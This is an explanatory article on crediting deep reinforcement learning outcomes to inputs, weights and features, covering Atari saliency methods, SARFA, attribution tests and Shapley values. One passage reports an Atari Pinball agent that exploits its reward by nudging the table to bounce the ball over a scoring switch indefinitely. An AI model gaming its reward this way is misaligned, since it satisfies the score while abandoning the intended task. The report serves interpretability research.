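# Attributing outcomes to inputs and parameters in deep reinforcement learning

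## What it means to credit an outcome to part of a deep reinforcement learning agent

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network controls an agent, which might be a program that plays a video game, steers a robot or writes software. Some of the agent's actions lead to rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network so that the agent tends to collect more reward next time.

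Attribution here means assigning credit or blame for a result to the parts of the system that produced it. If an agent loses a game, the cause may have been an object on the screen, a unit inside the network, a single weight, a bad move forty seconds earlier, or a stretch of misleading experience during training. An attribution method scores every candidate of one type, such as every weight, and a high score is supposed to mean that the candidate mattered. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining these agents. It is surprisingly hard to establish whether a given set of scores is right.

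### How the agent learns to act

At each step, an agent receives an *observation*, a set of numbers such as the pixels of recent game frames, and picks an action. The *environment*, such as a game, then changes and returns a *reward*, a single number that is often zero. The *policy* is the rule that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish.

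Training aims to raise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) sets it to 0.99 for Atari games, so a point that arrives 100 steps later counts as much as about 0.37 of a point received now.

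The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The value of the state, V(s), is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from s onwards. The difference between them is the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's average one. If an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and the expected return is 6 for left and 4 for right, then V(s) is 5 and the advantages are +1 for left and −1 for right. In practice an agent has only estimates of these quantities, and researchers use the same names for the estimates.

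In a toy problem, the agent can keep a table with one Q-value for every pair of state and action. Atari games have too many states for a table. The console's memory holds 1,024 bits, which capture the true state of the game according to *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018), and 1,024 bits have about 10³⁰⁸ possible settings. A neural network therefore replaces the table, taking the observation as input and outputting one Q-value for each action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced this design as the deep Q-network (DQN).

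Training a DQN involves comparing the network's estimates with one another and with the rewards received, without ever showing it the correct action. Suppose the network gives the chosen action a Q-value of 5.0, the agent then receives a reward of 1, and the best Q-value at the next step is 4.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 4.5 = 5.455, so the estimate was 0.455 too low, and the algorithm adjusts each weight slightly, in proportion to that weight's effect on the estimate. Sorokin and colleagues did this every four steps over 5 million steps, or about 1.25 million times, each time with a batch of 32 transitions drawn from a memory of 500,000. The trained agent takes the action with the largest output, so its policy is defined only implicitly, by the weights. Other algorithms train a policy network directly, often alongside a second network that estimates the return.

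### An action, a prediction and an outcome

The question "Why did the agent do well?" is ambiguous. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes the agent's *behaviour* (which action it takes), the *outcome* (what follows from its actions, usually measured as expected return) and a *prediction* (an estimate of that outcome by the agent or an observer).

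Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs through a city, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right and the car turns right, but a left turn would have led to the destination by a route of the same length. The arrow therefore explains the turn but doesn't affect the length of the journey. The car ignores the distance on the sign, so the distance affects neither the turn nor the journey, but an observer who wanted to predict how far the car still had to go would look at it first. Whether a part of the sign deserves credit therefore depends on whether the question is about the car's action, the length of the journey, or predicting the distance left.

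A Q-network's outputs both predict returns and determine the action, so it is easy to confuse explaining a prediction with explaining an action. If a feature of the screen raises every Q-value by 2, a method that attributes the size of the largest Q-value will give that feature a high score. But removing the feature would not change the agent's action, because the ranking of the actions would stay the same. Explaining the action requires attributing the difference between Q-values.

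*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three authors, makes a related point. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Applied to an agent's value estimates, they explain the estimates as predictions and have no relation to how the agent acts or how well it performs. Applied to the policy, they explain the agent's decisions but still not its performance. Beechey and colleagues also argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes.

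An attribution also has to specify which outcome it explains, because an agent's Q-value and its game score measure different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes how DQN training clips every reward to between −1 and 1. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, a seven-point brick then counts the same as a one-point brick. The Q-value estimates a discounted sum of these clipped rewards, so an attribution could be right about the Q-value and wrong about the score.

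The candidates for credit vary as much as the targets. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes between methods that score features of the observation, methods that score steps of the episode, and methods that score records in the training data. It puts policies that people can read directly, such as decision trees, in a further group. Other researchers score the internal parts of the network: single units, the channels into which an image network groups its units, and individual weights.

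### Counting the weights of one small network

The standard Atari network, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, takes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers as input. Preprocessing shrinks each colour screen from 210 by 160 pixels to 84 by 84 in greyscale, and the observation consists of the last four frames, which lets the network detect movement, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. The game's true state fits in 128 bytes, so most of the input is redundant. The ball alone may cover several pixels in each of the four frames, and credit that belongs to the ball can be spread over all of these pixels or concentrated on a few.

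The next three layers are convolutional. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Each unit also adds a constant, its bias, and replaces a negative result with zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The next layer has 512 units, each connected to every output of the last convolutional layer. The final layer turns their 512 outputs into Q-values without replacing negative values with zero. With all 18 joystick actions, the count is as follows.

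| Layer | Weights + biases | Parameters | Output values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 × (8 × 8 × 4) + 32 | 8,224 | 20 × 20 × 32 = 12,800 |
| Second convolution | 64 × (4 × 4 × 32) + 64 | 32,832 | 9 × 9 × 64 = 5,184 |
| Third convolution | 64 × (3 × 3 × 64) + 64 | 36,928 | 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 |
| Fully connected | 3,136 × 512 + 512 | 1,606,144 | 512 |
| Output | 512 × 18 + 18 | 9,234 | 18 |
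| Total | | 1,693,362 | 21,650 |

Sorokin and colleagues report the same total for the game Seaquest. Almost 95 percent of the parameters sit in the fully connected layer.

This is a tiny network by current standards. Kimi K3, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3* (2026), about 1.65 million times as many. Its developers used reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. The October 2026 release post from Kimi, Moonshot's brand for these models, describes the follow-up K3.1 Pro as the same model with much more of this training, across hundreds of domains. In this kind of training, the observation is the text so far, which can be up to a million tokens (word fragments) long, and each new token is an action. Only about 104 billion parameters are active for any one token, and they vary with the token, so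 the set of weights that could deserve credit changes from step to step.

### From a weight to a return

Slightly increasing a single weight in the first layer of the Atari network changes up to 400 activations, because the weight's filter is applied at 400 positions on the screen. These changes pass through the four remaining layers and alter the 18 Q-values. If the two highest Q-values were 5.2 and 5.1, and the gap between them narrows by less than 0.1, the agent picks the same action and the game continues as it would have. If the gap narrows by more than 0.1, the agent picks a different action, which moves the paddle to a different place and changes the next screen. Every later observation then follows from a different history.

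Changing a weight tends to affect the return in jumps. Many changes have no effect, but a slightly larger one can make the agent lose the game. The effect can't be determined from the network alone, because it also depends on how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

Size makes each link of this chain harder to trace. Every decision involves 28,224 inputs and 1.69 million weights. The Atari agent repeats each action for four frames, so at 60 frames per second it makes 15 decisions a second, or 4,500 in a five-minute game. Over that game, the single first-layer weight is used in 1.8 million multiplications.

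A brute-force approach would change one weight at a time, let the agent play on, and compare scores. If chance in the game made 100 five-minute games necessary for each weight, testing every weight would take about 1,600 years of play at normal speed. That might still be feasible, because emulators run far faster and computers can play many games in parallel. Interactions between weights are a more serious problem. Two weights can be redundant, so that removing either one has no effect but removing both ruins the agent's play. The network has about 1.4 trillion pairs of weights (and 398 million pairs of input numbers), and larger groups can interact too.

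Compare the cart-pole, a classic exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The state has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A linear controller multiplies each by a fixed gain and adds up the results:

u = −(k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + k₃x₃ + k₄x₄)

*Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a linear controller as optimal when the physics near the upright position is approximated as linear and the costs are quadratic. In *A General Markov Decision Process Framework for Directly Learning Optimal Control Policies* (2019), a linear controller reached the maximum score of 200 after a few hundred episodes.

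Here, attributing an action to its inputs takes only arithmetic. The angle contributes −k₃x₃ to the force, whatever the other three numbers are, and the four contributions add up to the total force. An engineer can also work out on paper how a different gain would affect later states, because near the upright position the state after t steps is roughly (A − BKᵀ)ᵗ times the starting state, where A and B describe the physics and K holds the four gains. Testing the gains by brute force takes 400 episodes instead of 169 million games, and there are six pairs of gains to check.

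Credit is somewhat hard to divide even in this controller. Without the gain on the pole's angle, the pole falls over however well the other three gains are chosen, but the angle gain can't keep the pole up alone either. Asking how many of the 200 points belong to each gain is a bit like asking which factor contributes more to a product. With only four gains, though, one can at least describe how the score depends on all of them together instead of dividing the credit. Linear controllers are too limited to offer this way out for every task. In *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control* (2020), linear learning balanced the pole but failed on two harder tasks.

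### What a reliable attribution would have to do

An attribution can look convincing and still be wrong, so it needs tests that do not rely on its looks.

The *intervention test* checks whether the scores predict what happens when somebody changes the component. If a method gives the ball a high score for the current action, then erasing the ball should change the action more often than erasing a patch with a low score. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual version, which is to remove the features, steps or training records with the highest scores and check that the agent's performance drops substantially, then remove those with low scores and check that little happens. The test has to measure the effect on the same target that the scores are for. Changing the arrow on the road sign changes the turn but not the length of the journey, so a high score for the arrow passes only if the target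 is the turn. The kind of change also matters, since blurring an object, blacking it out and moving it elsewhere may have different effects.

The *equivalence test* checks whether networks that compute the same thing receive the same attribution. For example, one can multiply the bias and incoming weights of one of the 512 units in the fully connected layer by ten, and divide its outgoing weights by ten. Because a ReLU's output scales with its input, every Q-value stays the same on every screen. But a method that ranks weights by size now gives a different ranking. So does a method that adds 0.01 to each weight and records the effect, because the same change to an outgoing weight now has ten times the effect. Setting a weight to zero has the same effect in both networks. Reordering the units along with their weights also leaves the Q-values unchanged, so "unit 37" identifies a particular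 unit only within one copy of the network. A looser version of the test compares agents that were trained from different random starting weights and play about equally well. Disagreement between their attributions is weaker evidence against a method, since the agents may really work differently.

An attribution passes the *training test* if it depends on what the network learned. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers destroys the agent's skill, so an explanation of that skill should change too. A method that only traces the outlines of objects on the screen fails this test. Its maps would look sensible, because the objects in a game usually matter, but they would look the same for an expert agent and for one that had never played. The method passes the equivalence test only because it ignores the network. Ranking weights by size has the opposite fault, since the ranking changes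 with training but also changes under a rescaling that leaves the agent's behavior unchanged.

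## How saliency maps score the parts of an agent's input

A saliency map scores every pixel of one observation and displays the scores as a heat map over the screen. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) called such maps the most common explanation for agents that learn from images. Most of the methods began as ways to explain image classifiers. Some calculate how an output would respond to tiny changes in the pixels, some trace the output back through the network, and others alter the frame and run the network again. A few agents contain layers whose weights can serve directly as a map.

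These methods all explain a number that the network outputs for one observation, and none of them simulates the rest of the game. So at best they account for an action or a prediction, not an outcome.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the derivative of an output y with respect to each input number xₚ, usually without its sign:

Sₚ = |∂y/∂xₚ|

The full set of derivatives is the Jacobian. One backward pass through the network gives all 28,224 of them for the standard Atari input, so this method, along with relevance propagation, takes the least computation. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) applied the method to a network that calculates the state value and the advantages in separate streams and then combines them into Q-values. They made one map from the derivative of the state value and another from the derivative of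 the best action's advantage.

A derivative measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In the linear cart-pole controller, the derivative of the force with respect to the pole's angle is −k₃ at every angle, while the angle's contribution is −k₃x₃, which is zero when the pole is upright. In a deep network, the derivative can also be zero even when a larger change in the input would affect the output. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 0.5), where x is the brightness of one pixel. At x = 0.3 the derivative is zero, so the map shows the pixel as irrelevant, although a bright ball there would activate the unit.

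SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the derivatives over noisy copies of the frame. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) used 20 copies. Plain gradients are still used, and no longer only for explanation. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps only the pixels with the largest gradients of a value function. It uses the resulting images to train the part of the agent that processes visual input, so a mistake in the map could affect what the agent learns.

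### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the network's output among the input pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) states its main condition, that the pixel scores must add up to the output (ΣRₚ = f(x)), so the scores for a Q-value of 5 sum to 5.

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ down to the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, which is its activation aᵢ times the connecting weight wᵢⱼ:

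Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Suppose a unit with a relevance of 4 receives contributions of +6 and −2 from two inputs. The basic rule assigns them 6 and −2. A popular family of rules treats positive and negative contributions separately, giving α times the relevance to the positive ones and −β times the relevance to the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Beylier and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0 for Atari, which would assign 4 and 0. For a simulated human arm they used α = 2 and β = 1, which would assign 8 and −4. All three pairs add up to 4, so requiring the scores to sum to the unit's relevance doesn't determine which pair is right.

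The positive-only rule also fails the equivalence test. For positive inputs, x₁ + x₂ equals ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁). When both inputs are 1, the rule gives each a score of 1 if the network computes the first expression, but gives 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂ if it computes the second. The basic rule gives each input a score of 1 in both cases.

Pixels need a separate rule because the basic rule would never assign relevance to a black pixel, which has the value zero. Beylier and colleagues therefore distributed relevance in the first layer according to the squared weights, regardless of each pixel's brightness.

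Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, point out that existing rules assume positive inputs and outputs, whereas a robot's joint positions and motor torques are centred on zero. If one torque is positive and another negative, their relevances can cancel in the last hidden layer. Kim and Choi flipped the sign of each negative input together with its weights, which leaves the network's calculation unchanged, and propagated the absolute value of each torque. They then weighted each joint by how far its torque moved the end of the arm.

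### Covering, blurring and erasing parts of the frame

Perturbation methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, so they automatically pass the equivalence test and also work on programs without useful derivatives, such as the chess engine Stockfish.

*Occlusion* slides a square patch of a fixed colour across the frame. If I is the original frame, I′ the frame with the patch, and q the Q-value of the action that the agent chose in I, the pixels under the patch score

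S = q(I) − q(I′)

A grey or black square removes information but also adds some, since it has edges and a colour of its own. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, give the example of a grey square that makes an image classifier more confident that it is looking at an elephant. They chose to blur instead. Their method mixes the frame with a blurred copy A of itself, using a soft round mask M centred on one pixel:

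I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. Near the centre the frame is mostly blurred, and further away it is unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues describe this as adding uncertainty about position: a blurred ball could be anywhere within the smudge. Their agents had a policy output (the actor) and a value output (the critic), and each got its own map:

S_π = ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

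S_V = ½(V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π stands for the logits, the numbers that a softmax function turns into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues found that logits gave sharper maps than probabilities. However, the score can be high even when the policy has not changed, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability the same. Squaring also discards the direction of the change.

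They calculated one score every five pixels, so an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 blurred copies. Blurring doesn't change the inside of an area of uniform colour, so the inside of an empty region scores zero even if the agent depends on that region being empty.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, perturbed whole objects. Their program finds objects such as ghosts and pellets by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them (template matching), paints over one object at a time in the background colour, and records

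w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where sₒ is the frame without the object. They call an object with a positive w "good", because removing it lowers the Q-value, and one with a negative w "bad". These labels describe the network's estimate, which could itself be mistaken about the object. With k objects the method takes 2k runs of the network, far fewer than blurring takes, but it can't score anything for which there is no template.

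### Random masks and local linear models

Occlusion changes one place at a time. RISE covers many places at once. It creates N coarse random grids, keeps each cell with probability p, enlarges the grids smoothly to the size of the frame, and multiplies the frame by each resulting mask Mᵢ. A pixel λ then scores

S(λ) = (1/pN) Σᵢ q(I × Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

A pixel's score is roughly the average Q-value over the masks that leave it visible. Suppose half the masks leave a pixel visible, and the Q-value averages 4 with the pixel visible and 3 with it hidden. The pixel then scores 4. A pixel with no influence scores 3.5, the overall average, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

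LIME first divides the frame into *superpixels*, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It blacks out different combinations of them and fits a linear model to the results:

q ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each z is 1 if its superpixel is visible and 0 if not, and the fit gives some altered frames more weight than others. The weights w are the scores. In effect, LIME replaces the network with something like the cart-pole controller, whose contributions are easy to read. The replacement is only as good as the linear fit, and it can't represent redundancy between superpixels. The scores also depend on how the frame is divided. If the ball ends up in the same superpixel as the wall behind it, they share one score.

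### SARFA and the difference between actions

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, objected that the earlier scores do not isolate the chosen action. In one of their chess positions, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps the black rook and queen. The white queen plays no part in this, but removing it changes the value of every move, so the scores of Greydanus and of Iyer both mark it as important. Removing a black pawn from c6 also changes the policy, because it makes a different bishop move more attractive, but the pawn has little to do with the move Stockfish played.

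Their alternative is Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA). It starts by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. For the chosen action â,

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

and the drop in this probability after the perturbation, which turns s into s′, is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If the perturbation raises or lowers all the Q-values equally, Δp is zero. Next, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the remaining ones, which gives a distribution P_rem before and after the perturbation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the two distributions differ:

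D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) ln[P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)], summed over all a ≠ â

SARFA converts this into a similarity K, which is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

K = 1/(1 + D)

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

Suppose the Q-values are (2, 1, 0), so the agent chooses the first action, which has a softmax probability of 0.67. The table shows how the blur method's formula, applied to the Q-values, would score four perturbations.

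| Q-values after the perturbation | Half the squared change | Drop in the chosen Q-value | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The perturbation that gives (1, 1, 0) removes the chosen action's lead. The one that gives (2, 0, 1) only swaps the Q-values of the two rejected actions, but the blur formula scores it twice as high. SARFA scores the first perturbation higher. It also gives a score of zero to the perturbation that lowers all three Q-values by 1, which both older formulas score highly. SARFA's ranking is therefore better for explaining an action.

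The last row suggests that the divergence affects the score less than the formula implies. Reshuffling the other actions only lowers the score from 0.39 to 0.36. When Δp is small, the harmonic mean is close to 2Δp for almost any K.

Puri and colleagues describe the SARFA score as lying between 0 and 1, but if a perturbation makes the chosen action more likely, Δp is negative and the score can be negative too, or undefined when Δp equals −K. A program needs an extra rule for this case, such as setting the score to zero. The appendix of the benchmark by Huber and colleagues gives K as the divergence D itself instead of 1/(1 + D). Under that version, the perturbation to (1, 1, 0) would score 0 because the other two actions keep their relative standing, which is when K should have its maximum value of 1.

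### Attention layers built into the agent

An attention layer calculates weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step, and these weights can serve as a saliency map without further calculation. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a mask-based design, in which the layer multiplies the network's internal feature maps by weights, and a patch-based design, in which it selects K patches of the image and discards the rest. Saulières also describes an agent with attention over inputs that are not images.

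An attention weight shows how much of a signal passes through, but later layers may not use that signal. Mask-based designs also locate the signal only roughly. If the weights apply to the 7 × 7 grid that the standard Atari network produces after its third convolution, each cell draws on a 36 × 36 pixel square, or 18 percent of the screen. Selecting patches gives a firmer guarantee, since a discarded patch can affect the action only by influencing which patches the layer selects. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) compares attention maps with blur maps of the same agents to see whether they highlight the same parts of the screen, which would be reassuring but wouldn't show that either map is right.

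### What the original authors took the maps to show

Researchers used these maps mainly to work out an agent's strategy. In the racing game Enduro, Wang and colleagues found that the state value was sensitive to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage was sensitive to the picture only when a car was directly ahead. They concluded that the choice of action hardly matters on an empty road.

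Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's paddle. They inferred that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves and had overfitted to this opponent, since the ball and the opponent move deterministically. In Space Invaders, the actor's map, and then the critic's, narrowed to a single alien before a shot, and they interpreted this as aiming. They also used maps to diagnose weak agents. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent's map did not highlight the ghosts, and when they checked the rewards, they found no penalty for being caught.

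The Pong saliency map shows that the agent hardly needed the current image of the ball, but the agent may still have relied on the ball's position. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a memory. If it could predict the ball's position from earlier frames, blurring the ball would have had little effect.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that, after long training on Atari Pinball, an agent's LRP maps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers. When they watched the games, they saw that the agent did not use the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball passed back and forth over a switch indefinitely. The maps prompted this discovery, but the recorded play is stronger evidence for it. They also interpreted LRP maps from Breakout as showing that the agent digs a tunnel, as Greydanus and colleagues did with blur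 maps. Other researchers later tested this claim.

Puri and colleagues interpreted their chess saliency maps as revealing tactical ideas. For example, when Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7, SARFA highlights the rook that will deliver checkmate and the bishop that guards the king's escape square. Such interpretations became common in the literature. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents' behaviour.

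### Choices that the user has to make

Every saliency map depends on settings that don't come from the agent. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings for their comparison and considered only those that took at most three seconds per map. Even at three seconds per map, mapping all 4,500 decisions of a five-minute game would take almost four hours.

The choice of which output to explain may matter most. In the game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15 but an average gap of only about 0.04 between the best and second-best actions. A map of the Q-value will therefore mostly show what makes the situation good or bad, even when the user wants to know why the agent moved left. Consistent with this, Huber and colleagues found that every method except SARFA regularly highlighted the score display, which is highly informative about a state's value,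 while none of the SARFA maps they examined did. Beylier and colleagues explained the last hidden layer instead of an output. In two of their four algorithms, the policy and the value share that layer, so the map covers both.

Small gaps also affect SARFA. Suppose an agent with 18 actions rates its choice 0.04 above 17 equal alternatives, and perturbing a pixel puts it 0.04 below them. The agent now chooses a different action, but the softmax probabilities barely move and SARFA gives the pixel a score of only about 0.008. The pixel may still rank first on the map, but the size of its score is a poor guide to whether the action would change.

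Patch size sets how much of the input is scored as one part. A small patch may hide only half of the ball, while a large one may hide both the ball and the paddle when they meet. The colour used to cover a part defines what it means to remove it. Huber and colleagues found that maps made with black patches did well when the test also covered parts of the input in black, but poorly when it used random noise.

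Methods also differ in how they distribute relevance across the input. In a version of Pong that Beylier and colleagues built, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring each put more than 60 percent of the relevance on the background, while LRP put more on the objects. The first three methods also gave more relevance to the agent's score display than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suggest this may be because relevance for the paddle spreads to the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. Trends over training mostly agreed across the methods even where the amounts differed, so the trends are probably safer to report.

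These choices would matter less for the cart-pole, because its four inputs have only 16 subsets and an engineer could test all of them. An 84 × 84 screen has 7,056 pixel positions and about 10²¹²⁴ subsets, so a method can test only a tiny fraction of them, and its settings determine which ones.

Correlation between pixels makes the result depend even more on that choice. Suppose the four pixels of a ball are always equally bright, and one network calculates 4x₁ while another calculates x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄. Their outputs are the same on every frame, so the rewards could never favour one over the other, but their gradient maps are (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). If each pixel has a brightness of 1, blacking out the first pixel reduces the output from 4 to 0 in the first network and from 4 to 3 in the second. Blacking out the whole ball reduces both outputs to 0. A patch the size of the ball therefore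 gives both networks the same score, while changing a single pixel can give them different scores even though the two agents play identically.

### Frames the network never met in training

The two networks differ only on frames in which part of the ball is missing, which never occur in the game. This is a general problem for perturbation methods. Training adjusts the weights to give useful outputs on frames that the game produces, but it doesn't determine what the network should output for a Pong screen with a grey square on it or a Breakout screen with half the picture missing. If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of the ball or an unfamiliar edge that happens to activate some filters.

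Huber and colleagues started from completely overwritten frames and uncovered the pixels step by step. Some agents gave strongly negative Q-values to the overwritten frames. When random noise covered the pixels, the average Q-value result for Breakout and Space Invaders was negative for all five methods in their main comparison. A negative return is impossible in these games because the score never falls.

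A perturbation can also produce a familiar frame that shows a different game state. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so a black patch over the wall in Breakout looks like a hole in the bricks. The resulting change in the Q-value reflects the agent's estimate for a different stage of the game. Erasing the ball in Pong can have a similar effect, because the ball disappears briefly after each point.

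RISE and LIME hide many parts of the screen at once, so their altered frames probably differ most from the frames the network was trained on. Blurring and object masking stay closer to the training frames. Gradients don't require an altered frame, but Greydanus and colleagues point out that following a gradient usually leads away from realistic images, so the derivative describes a change that the game would never make. LRP avoids this problem by using only the activations from the real frame, but it therefore doesn't show what would happen if the frame were different.

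In chess it is easier to keep the altered positions valid. Puri and colleagues never remove a king, and they compare only moves that are legal both before and after the change. They acknowledge that SARFA could still remove the paddle from Pong. They also note that it can't assign importance to an empty square, because it only removes things, and that its scores may be wrong when features depend on one another, because it scores each feature separately. Removing features in groups, as methods based on Shapley values do, addresses the last problem but requires running the network on many more frames that never appeared in its training.

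## Shapley values for actions, value estimates and returns

Hiding one feature at a time fails when two features carry the same information. The agent can rely on either one while the other is missing, so both score zero, even if hiding both would change the action. Shapley values deal with this by measuring the effect of adding each feature to every subset of the others. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for games in which players form coalitions.

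Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament with 100 seats, in which parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two do. All three therefore have the same Shapley value, 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

### The formula and its axioms

The calculation starts from a *characteristic function* v(C), which gives the result when only the players in the set C take part. For an agent, the players are the n features of the observation, and v(C) might be the probability that the agent turns right when it knows only the features in C. The Shapley value of feature i is

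φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where C runs over all subsets that leave out i, including the empty one. In other words, reveal the features one by one in a random order, note how much v changes when feature i appears, and average this change over all n! orders.

Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms. *Efficiency* requires the scores to add up to the difference between v with all features and v with none. *Symmetry* requires two features to get the same score if adding either one to any subset of the others has the same effect. *Nullity* requires a feature that never changes v to score zero. *Linearity* requires that if v is a weighted sum of two other characteristic functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Nullity does not seem to follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence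 of them. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies the other three but gives credit even to a feature that never changes v.

With two features, the calculation fits in a few lines. Take the self-driving car at its first junction, where the sign has an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. Suppose the car turns right for certain if it can see the arrow, the distance or both, and picks a direction at random if it sees neither. If the arrow appears first, it raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1. If the distance appears first, the arrow adds nothing. The arrow's Shapley value is the average:

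φ(arrow) = ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

The distance also gets 0.25, and the two scores add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires. Hiding one feature at a time would have given both a score of zero.

Now suppose the car picks a direction at random whenever it can't see the arrow. The arrow then adds 0.5 in either order, so it gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0.

### Filling in the missing features

Both cars turn right when they see the whole sign. They differ only in what they do when part of it is missing. A trained policy doesn't define what to do in that case, because a network can't run without a number for every input. Whoever computes the scores has to make an assumption about how the policy handles missing inputs, and that assumption can change the scores completely.

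In their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states that match the known features, in proportion to how often the agent visits them:

π̃ₛᵃ(C) = E[π(S, a) | S_C = s_C]

They prove that no other policy restricted to the features in C comes closer to the original in mean squared error.

The car passes two signs, "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles". A distance of 10 miles appears only on the first sign, so the distance alone is enough to infer a right turn. The arrow and the distance therefore get 0.25 each. However, this car reads only the arrow, so repainting the first sign as "right, 2 miles" would not change the turn. The attribution fails the intervention test because it gives the distance half of the credit for an action that the distance did not affect.

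The alternative, the *marginal* version, keeps the known features and copies the rest from a randomly chosen state, whether or not they match. A feature that the policy ignores then always scores zero, and the arrow gets the full 0.5. But like black patches on an Atari screen, this method can give the policy inputs that never occur in the environment, such as the sign "left, 10 miles". Beechey and colleagues prefer the *conditional* version because a policy's response to an impossible observation is hard to interpret, and because real networks rarely ignore an input completely.

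In the two networks that play identically but calculate 4x₁ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ from the pixels of a ball, the conditional version gives all four pixels equal scores, because each pixel reveals the brightness of the whole ball. The marginal version gives all the credit to the first pixel in the first network and splits it evenly among the four pixels in the second. The conditional version therefore passes even a strict equivalence test, but only by ignoring which pixels the network uses.

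### Separate scores for actions, predictions and returns

SVERL has a different characteristic function for each target. To explain a prediction, it averages the value estimate v̂ in the same way as the policy:

v̂ₛ(C) = E[v̂(S) | S_C = s_C]

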